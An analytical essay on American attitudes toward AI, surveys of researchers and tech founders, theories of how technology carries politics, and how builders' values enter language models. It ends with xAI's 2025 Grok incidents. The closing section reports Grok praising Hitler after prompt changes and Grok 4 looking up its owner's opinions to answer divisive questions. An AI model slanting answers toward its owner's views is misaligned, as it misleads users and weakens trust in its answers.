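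**Harm to society.** The best explanation for why some people use AI but dislike it is that they expect it to benefit them but harm society. In Pew's February survey, respondents were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years (40% negative, 16% positive) than about its effect on themselves (31% negative, 23% positive). A student can be glad of a chatbot that explains calculus and still think schools would be better without it. The rise in worries about schools and the environment also fits this explanation, since one person can't prevent either harm by giving up a chatbot.

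Nilay Patel offers yet another explanation, that the makers see everything as something to automate, but it concerns the products more than the polls.

### Does familiarity breed dislike?

Some commentators think people turn against AI as they learn more about it. Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, bases this claim on Gallup's survey. The share of adults who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% between 2024 and 2026, and the share who think it does more harm than good also rose.

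Two numbers rising together don't show that the same people moved both. Pew's February survey can compare people who know more with people who know less:

| Heard or read about AI | Expect good for society | Expect harm to society | Expect good for themselves | Expect harm to themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 20% | 39% | 29% | 31% |
| A little | 13% | 41% | 17% | 31% |

People who had heard a lot about AI were somewhat more hopeful than others and no more fearful. The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that hearing more about AI makes people more negative. The share who had heard a lot rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025, while Gallup's "more harm than good" share fell. In 2026, when opinion became more negative, the share who had heard a lot rose by only one point.

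Adults under 30 have heard the most about AI, use it the most and have turned against it the fastest. High earners have also heard a lot about it, but they are more hopeful. Knowing about AI probably makes people more certain of the views their circumstances already inclined them toward.

### Distrust of the companies

Public distrust of the companies matters more to the critics' argument than public dislike of the tools. Anil Dash finds large language models useful, and a claim that a few firms have too much control would be just as serious if everyone liked chatbots.

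Many people don't trust companies to use AI responsibly. In Pew's February survey, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 8% had a great deal or quite a bit. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, and that among adults under 30 the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

Distrust of the companies can't explain the recent change in overall public opinion, though, because Pew's figure was also 59% in 2024. Two years ago Democrats and Republicans distrusted the companies about equally, but now 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans distrust them. The most likely reason for the split is that technology executives have become associated with the Trump administration, which would mean that part of the distrust is political.

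The questions are also broader than the critics' claims. Gallup's term "businesses" covers any shop or insurer that uses AI, and people may doubt that a company is careful without objecting to its size. In the same Pew survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, which is a good reason to distrust small companies too. None of these polls included a question about whether too few firms control AI, so they show support for the critics only on a related issue.

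Low public confidence in the government is another difficulty for critics who want it to step in. Americans have even less confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively than in the companies to behave well, and 67% have little or no confidence in the government to do so. According to Labow, about eight in ten still want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. But 39% trust neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusts either one.

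## Do the people who build AI hold different values from the public?

Most Americans doubt that companies will use AI responsibly. Critics' explanation is that the people who build it care about different things from everyone else. "The people who build it" can mean at least three groups, and the evidence about each is quite different. AI researchers study and design the models. Many more engineers, designers and product managers work in technology without doing AI research. The tech elite of founders, chief executives and investors decide what to fund and sell.

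### What AI researchers expect from AI

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from University College London (UCL). For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) listed about 165,000 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. In June 2024 they emailed a random sample of 99,516 and analysed 4,260 replies, 4.3% of those invited. The 7.6% response rate they report matches the number who started the survey.

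Researchers who think about AI's effects on society may be more willing to answer questions about them, so the survey could overstate how worried the field is. It also reflects universities more than companies, since 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

The UCL team compared these answers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives. Both groups, though, picked the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those in Britain answered much like the rest.

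Pew found a similar pattern in the United States. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts who had been authors or speakers at 21 AI conferences.

| Pew, August to October 2024 | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be good for the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
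| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Very worried about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Very worried about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

AI experts and the public differ widely on how much AI will benefit people, but they have similar levels of concern about several risks. The main exception is job losses, which 56% of the public were very worried about, compared with 25% of experts.

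Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. Since the overall figure was 56%, about three-quarters of the experts who answered must have been men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's.

An older survey separates hopes from fears more clearly. Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,352 scientists in the United States who had published on AI to rate the likelihood of various benefits and risks. The response rate was 8%. Bao and two colleagues published a revised analysis in 2025, sorting people by whether they expected large benefits, large risks, both or neither. O’Donovan and colleagues give the results:

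| Group | AI scientists | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high benefits, high risks) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive (high benefits, low risks) | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical (low benefits, high risks) | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous (middling on both) | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent (low on both) | 0.2% | 3.1% |

About 62% of scientists expected large benefits (the first two rows combined), compared with 26% of the public. Large risks were expected by 50% of scientists and 47% of the public (the ambivalent and sceptical rows combined). So in this survey the scientists were much more hopeful than the public but about as fearful. The public answered in early 2020 and the scientists in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, so today's percentages are probably different.

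### What researchers think of the industry

Many AI researchers share the critics' concerns about technology companies. In the UCL survey, a majority said the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and most wanted advanced models to be open source, though the survey did not define that term. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Among university researchers, 47% wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creator, compared with 43% of industry researchers and 37% of the British public. However, a quarter of the public had no opinion. When the "don't knows" are excluded, about half of both the public and the university researchers wanted explicit permission.

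But few researchers named the critics' main complaints when the UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by topic, assigning each up to three topics.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Concentrated power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk, such as human extinction | 3.4% |
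| Development for profit | 3.2% |
| Technology companies' behaviour | 2.1% |

Worries about concentrated power, profit and company behaviour add up to 9.2%, or less if some answers fell under more than one of them. That makes them about as common as misinformation, the third most common worry, but still a small minority.

But asking people for their biggest worry doesn't show how many share a particular worry. When the scientists in Bao's survey rated a list of possible consequences, the risk they rated most likely was that AI would "give some people too much power". Their average was 5.2 on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "likely", and the public's was 5.1. Researchers seem to agree that AI concentrates power, but most worry more about something else.

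Professional grievance may also partly explain the majority against industry's role in research. Most of the sample were university researchers, who have lost influence as expensive research has moved into companies. Pew's results suggest that a person's employer matters. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, nearly the same as the public's 59%, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. None of these surveys reported separate results for staff at frontier developers, the people critics mostly have in mind.

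Researchers seem to differ from the public over who should make decisions about AI. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, they tend to have a "deficit model" of the public, attributing people's objections to a technology to ignorance. They also want to involve the public "downstream, not upstream", after the main research decisions have been made. When asked to weigh explanation against accuracy, researchers were less concerned than the British public about being able to explain an AI system's decisions. The critics have a stronger case on these differences in values than on differences in optimism.

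Even so, two-thirds of the researchers in the UCL sample agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. In Bao's survey, 76% thought citizens should have a say in American AI regulation.

### Other people who work in technology

Developer surveys mostly cover tools rather than values. General surveys that include technology workers are useful for studying values, because people don't join them out of an interest in technology. *The high-tech elite?* (2026) uses the European Social Survey from 2012 to 2020 and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that people everywhere recognise the same basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement, but rank them differently.

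European technology workers gave more weight than others to openness to change, individualism and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), and less to conservative values. But only the developers stood out, because other staff in the industry had values much like those of professionals and managers elsewhere. A product manager at a software company may therefore differ from the public mainly in the way a lawyer or a bank manager does. The data end in 2020, so they can't show whether generative AI has attracted a different kind of person to the industry.

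American technology workers also lean liberal and distrust the establishment, according to research by Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling. In *Unique values among workers in tech*, an interview with their employer, the Institute for Futures Studies, they argue that firms have to heed these values because the staff are so skilled. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 fits that argument, but its 2026 deal to supply the US military fits it much less well.

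Some evidence suggests that technology workers and their bosses have moved apart politically. Riccardi (2025), in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, reported on an anti-Trump march in San Jose in April 2025. One marcher, a Google employee, had joined a walkout over immigration early in Trump's first term, as had Google's chief executive and a co-founder. No technology executives were seen at the San Jose march. In the 2024 election, Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, voted 68% to 28% for Kamala Harris, but it swung eight points towards Trump, the same as California as a whole. Most of the county's voters don't work in technology, so its results are only a rough guide to what technology workers think.

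### Founders and the free market

Critics such as Stephen Diehl describe the tech elite's values largely through its most extreme thinkers. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023), the Stanford political economist Malhotra warns that this method turns up "arcane and idiosyncratic ideologies" that may or may not affect politics. Malhotra prefers to ask many founders what they think.

In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra emailed 4,245 founders and chief executives of technology companies for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), and 691 (16%) replied. Just over 600 remained after they excluded people who were neither American citizens nor residents. Most were millionaires. For comparison, they put the same questions to political donors and the general public.

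Three-quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and about 9% had supported Trump. They were strongly in favour of redistribution. For example, 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 76% supported higher taxes on people earning more than $250,000. But 82% also thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of ordinary Democrats. The researchers asked everyone to choose among four combinations:

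| Government should | Founders | Democrats | Republicans | Millionaires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business and redistribute | 17.9% | 53.8% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Redistribute but not regulate tightly | 60.1% | 36.3% | 34.5% | 30.3% |
| Regulate but not redistribute | 2.8% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| Do neither | 19.3% | 3.9% | 27.4% | 28.8% |

About 21% of founders chose an option with tight regulation, roughly half the share among Republicans or among millionaires in general. In *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (Gelfand, 2020), Malhotra sums up the founders' attitude as letting markets work and redistributing income afterwards.

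Founders' opposition to regulation does not seem to come only from a wish to protect their own businesses. The researchers randomly assigned people to be asked either whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high or whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's increases were fair and 96% thought the florists' were, though founders had no stake in flowers. Most ordinary Democrats and Republicans thought the florists' increases were unfair.

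In another experiment, people rated on a four-point scale how far they agreed that government regulation does more harm than good. The industry in the question varied. Founders' agreement was 0.78 points higher for technology than for banks. The gap was the same among Democratic donors, who did not share the founders' stake in technology, so self-interest may not explain it. Among ordinary Democrats, the gap was 0.39 points.

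The researchers also surveyed Stanford students. Among those studying computer science, 57% chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. Founders may therefore bring this belief into the industry, although computer science students may also be influenced by the income they expect to earn there. Broockman accepts that self-interest explains some of the founders' views.

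Gregory Ferenstein, the journalist among the three authors, thinks optimism ties the founders' views together. In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley’s long-term politics*, he reports that 80% would put economic growth ahead of policies that ensured equality but held growth back. A founder who believes growth makes everyone richer can see removing obstacles to it as kind. Ferenstein says the dozens of founders he interviewed had a coherent philosophy, in response to the objection that founders are opportunists who are liberal only when they have nothing to lose. But a coherent philosophy can still be convenient, and founders can support a tax in a survey without having to pay it.

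These results support the critics on regulation. Founders differ from the public about whether governments should restrain companies, and most of the critics' remedies depend on governments doing so. The results don't support the idea that founders as a group are indifferent to poorer people.

The survey also provides little information about the people with the most power. Its typical respondent ran a company with about 100 employees. If a few firms control most of the computing power, the views of Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk matter far more than the average founder's.

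### The richest hundred

The very rich rarely answer surveys. For *A class for itself?*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) approached everyone on Forbes's 2017 list of the 100 richest people in technology and got one face-to-face interview, so they studied what these people had published instead. They compared 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified Twitter accounts in English with the same number from ordinary American users. They also read philanthropic pledges and the websites of charitable foundations.

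Researchers counted words connected with merit, democracy, money and power in tweets by the tech elite and by ordinary users. The elite used words about merit in 4,633 tweets and ordinary users in 2,267, so the researchers concluded that the elite has a more meritocratic worldview. But their list of merit words included "great", "value", "plus" and "important". A tweet announcing a great new product would count as being about merit, and "great" was one of the elite's two most common words. The difference may mostly reflect how business people write on Twitter.

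The claim about democracy is weaker still. Ordinary users were very slightly more likely to mention democracy in tweets that mentioned money (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among the elite, there was almost no correlation (0.01). The researchers took this to mean that the elite denies a link between money and democracy. The difference is too small to support much of a conclusion about anyone's beliefs, and people can leave a subject out of their tweets without denying it.

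The researchers acknowledge that public-relations staff may have written some of the tweets. They found that the tech elite did not differ from other extremely wealthy people in promising to "make the world a better place". They think the elite's good intentions are mostly sincere and the problem is how much influence great wealth gives its owners in a democracy, an argument that doesn't depend on counting words.

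### Has the tech elite moved to the right?

Many of the richest people in technology backed the Republicans in 2024, according to a Washington Post analysis of political donations by the 100 wealthiest Americans (summarised in FlowingData, 2025). They had turned against the Biden administration, which had criticised and policed their industry. Trump courted them by embracing cryptocurrency and promising to limit AI regulation. The investor David Sacks raised money for Trump's campaign and then became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

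During the 2024 campaign, several observers thought reports of a realignment were exaggerated. Anna Massoglia of OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, told CBS News that an anti-establishment conservative faction was becoming more active but that the large, traditionally Democratic companies were not switching sides. Eight of Biden's top twenty contributors had come from Silicon Valley, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Many leaders give to both parties, as Fortune (2024) noted, so one donation to a Republican is weak evidence of a change in allegiance.

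In January 2025, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai attended Trump's inauguration, and Zuckerberg gave $1 million to the inauguration fund. But Trump had threatened the previous summer to imprison Zuckerberg, so he may have given the money to protect himself. Companies that need government contracts or fear antitrust cases have reasons to be friendly to any president.

The founders' survey suggests how founders could switch parties without changing their views. Malhotra told The Hill in 2024 that wealthy technology entrepreneurs had been "very left-wing" on most issues other than regulation. Regulation was the one area where they already agreed with Republicans. Once Democrats began to regulate technology more actively and AI greatly raised the stakes, a founder who had always disliked regulation might have given it priority over healthcare or taxes. Others may have changed their views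 altogether. The 2017 survey can't distinguish between the two groups, so a new survey of founders would be needed to find out how many changed their views.

Either way, the elite isn't united, since AI money went to both sides of the regulation debate in the 2026 midterms.

### What the gap in optimism means

Pew's figures of 56% and 17% are forecasts, so they can't show by themselves that experts and the public want different things. Two people may both want cheap medicine and secure jobs and disagree only about whether AI will provide them. The UCL questions about permission to use people's work, or about explaining decisions, come closer to measuring values.

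Experts may be more hopeful about AI because they know more about what it can do. They aren't optimistic about everything. Pew found that 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, which would be unlikely if experts simply liked AI. But knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because male and female experts presumably know about as much as each other, yet they differed by 27 points in optimism. The gap between men and women in the general public was only 10 points.

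Self-interest probably matters too. Experts at companies trusted companies more than university experts did, and in the UCL survey, almost no researchers at firms named the environment as their main worry, compared with 2% at universities. But university researchers, who generally don't own shares in OpenAI, were also optimistic.

A third possibility is that optimistic people choose the field, since few people spend ten years on a technology they expect to do harm. Bao found that scientists who believed most strongly in science as a way of understanding the world expected more benefits from AI, and that liberal scientists were more likely than conservative ones to be sceptical. These scientists had all published in the field, so their general outlook was affecting their judgement of AI. But the effects were modest, with political views and attitudes to science together explaining less than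 a tenth of the differences in how much benefit scientists expected.

The UCL team suggests that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those further away. The researchers it surveyed do have a wide range of worries, but they are more convinced of AI's benefits than the public is.

Both groups may also be right about how AI will affect their own lives. Three-quarters of Pew's experts expected to gain personally from AI, and they probably will, since employers compete for people who understand it. About three-quarters of both experts and the public expected AI to reduce the number of cashier jobs. A cashier who expects to lose and a researcher who expects to gain can have the same values and equally accurate forecasts, but the researcher is better placed to influence what gets built.

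## Do builders' values shape AI products?

People who could influence a product may still have no effect on it. A car company full of keen cyclists would still make cars, because that is what its customers pay for. To show that the makers' values shape AI, critics need to identify how a belief gets into a product and provide evidence that customers or competitors don't explain the result better.

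### Bridges, bicycles and California

Scholars were arguing about this long before chatbots. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, claimed that an object's design can settle a question of power before anyone uses it. His famous example is about two hundred bridges over Long Island's parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, Robert Moses, who controlled much of New York's road and park building for decades, had them built low so that twelve-foot buses couldn't pass. This kept poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by bus, away from the new park at Jones Beach.

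The story is less well supported than its fame suggests. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to two interviews in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. American parkways generally banned buses and lorries anyway, and people without cars had other ways to reach Long Island's beaches. But Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, later measured the bridges and found that clearances on Moses's Southern State Parkway were substantially lower than on other parkways of the time, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* puts the usual difference at a foot or more.

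The other parkways banned buses too, so the ban can't explain the difference. A ban is also easier to reverse than a bridge. Joerges mentions a parkway near Washington where bus companies successfully lobbied to be let in. Low bridges would have made sense to someone who wanted to keep buses out for good, but that doesn't prove Moses thought this way.

Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, thought it was a mistake to search for Moses's true intentions. They called the story an urban legend that no amount of evidence would settle. Joerges (1999) replied in *Scams Cannot be Busted* that he had not been trying to debunk it. He mainly doubted whether any object holds power in its physical form, and would look for that power in the words of the people who speak for the object.

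Two of Winner's less famous examples are more useful for thinking about AI. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his factory in Chicago. They made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled men could run them, and McCormick wanted to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. He stopped using the machines after three years, once the union was gone.

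Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that saved $5 to $7 a ton but cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. Nobody plotted this outcome. Winner blames a long habit of research that suited large farms, which could produce this result whatever the researchers felt about small ones.

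Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, gave designers a smaller role, arguing that the groups who care about a technology settle its form between them. Their main example is the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model of the 1870s because it was fast and a bit dangerous, which is also why many women and older people wouldn't ride it. Inventors introduced the air-filled tyre to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until people using it started to win races. The groups more or less agreed on what a bicycle should be only after that.

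By this account, OpenAI's engineers are one group among several, along with users, employers, advertisers and regulators. Winner objected in a 1993 essay that the method covers only the groups whose views were heard. A history of how engineers and growers agreed on the harvester, for example, would barely mention California's farmworkers.

In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described the beliefs that Silicon Valley's builders were likely to hold. They argued that the West Coast had combined the hippies' love of personal freedom with the yuppies' faith in business. Both groups believed that new technology would set people free if governments kept out of the way. Barbrook and Cameron considered this ungrateful because public money had paid for much of the early work on computers and the internet. The 2017 survey of technology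 founders supports their account on regulation but not on welfare. The essay does not explain how an ideology would influence software.

### Patel's "software brain"

Nilay Patel, the editor-in-chief of The Verge, tries to fill that gap in *The People Do Not Yearn for Automation* (2026). His premise is that people in technology see the world as a series of databases that they can control with code. To them, Uber is a database of cars and riders, and YouTube is a database of videos. Patel calls this habit "software brain". It is a plausible description of what programming teaches people, but he doesn't measure how common it is, and his evidence comes largely from talking to executives on his podcast. People with the habit can also notice its limits. Simon Willison, who runs several coding agents at once, called the essay "a superb piece of commentary".

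Patel grants that this way of thinking works in business, where companies already run on software, own their data, and do much repetitive work. He thinks this is why Anthropic has concentrated on business customers and OpenAI has moved towards them. A simpler explanation is that businesses pay more, which would attract an AI company whatever its builders' values.

He then argues that it fails elsewhere, because databases never quite match reality. His best example is the law. Patel, a former lawyer, says ambiguity is central to the legal system. People expect a court to process the facts and return the right answer because legal language looks like code, with precise terms and precedents that lawyers reuse as programmers reuse software libraries. Because of the ambiguity, Patel is wary of a proposal for automated arbitration from Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan's supreme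 court, who thinks people would accept a worse result as fairer if they felt heard.

This premise fits older software better than it fits chatbots. A traditional program needs input in the right fields, while a language model can take a rambling email full of spelling mistakes and usually work out what the writer wants. Patel's own rule is that computers should adapt to people, and in this respect chatbots meet it better than any earlier software.

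Patel's claim that AI companies want people to make their lives readable by machines is better supported. Meeting software now comes with AI note-takers, and the design program Canva connects to corporate email. He quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who found people in Silicon Valley giving AI assistants their files, calendars and messages because the assistants become more useful the more they can see. This access is partly a technical requirement, since an assistant can't book a dentist's appointment without seeing the calendar, whoever designed it. The builders' outlook shows more in their assumption that people will give up this information in return for a more useful assistant.

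Patel's next premise is that most people don't want automation. Apple, Google and Amazon have spent more than a decade trying to interest the public in smart homes, and he says people just don't care. But people clearly do want some automation. Patel calls Marc Andreessen the embodiment of software brain, and an essay from Andreessen's investment firm a16z, *Smart homes and vegetable peelers* (2018), points out that washing machines and vacuum cleaners replaced entire jobs and freed people from drudgery. Washing machine owners don't have to write rules or hand over data, though, so a narrower version of Patel's premise still holds, which is that people dislike automation that gives them a system to manage.

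Patel concludes that software brain explains why people hate AI, and that better advertising won't help. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the same kind of people built products that the public welcomed. Krugman pointed out that Americans welcomed the internet, and the technology writer John Gruber, quoted in *Software Brain* (2026), a post on Michael Tsai's weblog, notes that smartphones met no such backlash either. If software brain produced Uber and YouTube, it can't by itself explain why people reacted so differently to AI. Patel could answer that AI requires much more of people. But Americans' concern rose most sharply in 2023, when chatbots mostly just answered typed questions.

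### Where values can get into a model

Developers also make many definite decisions while building a model, and each could let in somebody's values.

Values can first enter AI products through the choice of research goals. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They noted, sentence by sentence, which qualities the researchers claimed for their work. Nearly all the papers (96%) stressed performance, and large majorities stressed generality and efficiency. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. The share of papers with at least one author employed by a company rose from 24% to 55% between the two periods.

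A paper on a mathematical method has no particular reason to discuss society, but performance usually means an average score on a standard test, and an average can rise while results for a small group get worse. Researchers who are rewarded for the average can end up with a system that works badly for some people without disliking anybody, much as architects once left out ramps.

Developers next decide which text to train on. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages from Reddit links that had earned at least three points. This was an easy way to find decent writing, and it also meant that Reddit users' tastes shaped the model. Google cleaned C4, a large collection of web text, partly by discarding every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was meant to catch pornography, but Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that it also removed a disproportionate amount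 of text by and about minorities, including gay people.

People then rank the model's answers. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers acknowledged in 2022 that the result reflected the contractors' preferences, OpenAI's instructions to them, and its customers' requests. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Training on human feedback can change the opinions in a model's answers. Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues (2023) put questions from Pew's American polls to nine language models. The answers of models trained only to predict text were closest to those of people with lower incomes and less education. After human feedback, the answers moved towards those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. This is good evidence that the feedback matters, but it doesn't show that anyone at the companies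 wanted the shift. Raters told to prefer polite and careful answers might produce it by accident.

Companies also write down how a model should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. In the original method, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the constitution's principles, and Anthropic trained it on the rewritten versions. The 2023 version borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, sets out a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the company building a product on the model, then the user's. Some of OpenAI's rules can't be changed by that company or the user.

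These documents are the industry's most open statements of values. In each, a private company in effect decides what an assistant used by a billion people should refuse to do. Because the documents are public, outsiders can at least dispute those decisions.

The quickest way for a company to change a model's behaviour is to edit its system prompt, the text placed in front of every conversation, usually without the user seeing it. An employee can do this in minutes without retraining the model. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of 287 papers, found conflicting results on how well such prompts work. Some studies report that stating a value in the prompt makes answers safer or less biased. Others find that models follow values from their training, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values added later, or that they break explicit safety rules. Even the choice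 between "must" and "should" can change a model's answers. A regulator who reads the prompt therefore learns what the company wanted, which may differ from what users get.

Finally, someone has to decide what to sell and which features to switch on. Winner treated the decision to adopt a technology and the details of its design as separate political choices, and the same distinction applies to AI products. Whether an assistant remembers past conversations by default is a design detail, while whether to sell an artificial girlfriend at all is a larger choice, and companies have made different decisions about it. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok a flirtatious animated companion called Ani.

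### What 19 models wrote about politicians

The best attempt to measure the outcome of these decisions is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. For the study, researchers at Ghent University and the Public University of Navarre tested 19 models. Earlier researchers had mostly given models political questionnaires, but these are unlike normal use, and small changes in wording can change the answers.

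The Ghent team asked about people instead. They chose 3,991 political figures from a database of famous people, keeping only those born after 1850 who were still alive in 1920 and whose Wikipedia entries existed in all six official languages of the United Nations. Each model got two prompts about each figure, in every one of the six languages it supported:

1. The team asked the model to describe the person ("Tell me about Edward Snowden"), with no hint that they were interested in its opinion.
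2. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

They converted the answers to numbers from 0 to 1. They had labelled each person with tags from a set of 61, such as support for the European Union or involvement in corruption. For each combination of model and language, they built a profile from the average score for each tag. One dimension, running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 55% of the variation between the profiles.

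Three kinds of difference stood out.

The same model's assessments of people varied with the language of the question. Models' answers were relatively favourable to figures associated with equality, human rights and the environment in English, French and Spanish, and to figures associated with support for Russia and criticism of the West in Russian.

Models made in the West rated advocates of minority rights and peace more favorably than other models did. The largest difference was between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists much higher, while the Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders much higher.

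Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, and Meta's models resembled it. xAI's Grok favoured figures associated with national sovereignty and central authority, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok.

Most people in the industry would not have predicted that last result. If models simply reflected their owners' politics, Claude and Grok would be far apart, since Anthropic's leaders and Elon Musk agree on very little politically. Models do differ between companies, but the differences don't closely match what is known about the companies' leaders.

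Buyl and colleagues didn't try to find the causes, because most developers reveal too little about how they build their models. Several causes don't involve the builders' intentions. GPT-4o describes Russian officials more positively when it writes in Russian, but it learned Russian largely from Russian sources, and probably nobody at OpenAI chose this result. Chinese rules introduced in 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese model's answers may reflect the government's values more than its engineers'. Buyl and colleagues also found that Baidu's model was more supportive of China and Russia than Alibaba's, and suggested that this was because Baidu was aiming at the domestic market while Alibaba had international ambitions.

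Teuken, a German model, is the closest thing to evidence that developers' intentions shape a model's values. Its developers wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and in French and Spanish it was a clear progressive outlier. But it was also one of the smallest models in the study, so some of the difference could be due to lower quality.

The method also has a weakness, because each model scored its own descriptions. If two models wrote the same neutral paragraph about a dissident and one rated it as hostile, identical text would get different scores. The team compared scores with each model group's average, which corrects for a model that rates everybody generously, but not for one that is biased specifically when rating descriptions of dissidents. Having one outside model or a panel of people score all the descriptions would solve this.

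The results are also old. The team tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 1.5 and other 2024 models, all of which the companies have since replaced several times. The study is still good evidence that choosing a model means choosing a slant, but it doesn't reliably show which slant any current product has.

### Grok and its owner

Outsiders could see Grok's owner, Elon Musk, intervene. He had promoted it as an alternative to chatbots he considered too "woke". Its political answers changed several times in 2025, and much of this happened in public.

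- In February, users found a line in the system prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed a new employee, and the company removed it.
- In May, Grok started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posted about, in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing its prompts.
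- In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had recently been deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk called this false, accused Grok of parroting the traditional media and said he was working on it.
- In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect. Within days it was praising Hitler. xAI deleted the posts, apologised and withdrew the instructions.

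The New York Times later asked successive versions of the chatbot 41 political questions. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues.

The first two incidents don't prove much about Musk, since the company blamed employees both times. The June and July changes are different, because he had said publicly that he disliked Grok's answers and meant to fix them. An owner can push a product towards his own views, but the tools for doing so are clumsy. In July, a couple of sentences in a prompt produced something that xAI had to take offline, and made some of the chatbot's answers more left-wing than before.

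When users asked Grok 4, which xAI released the day after the Hitler posts, for its opinion on a divisive subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk had posted about it. Willison saw it do this when he asked about Israel and Palestine, but he found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but that xAI had made it, so it looked for the company's or Musk's view. Musk's opinions therefore influenced the answers even though, by xAI's account, nobody had written them into the model. The company then told Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs.

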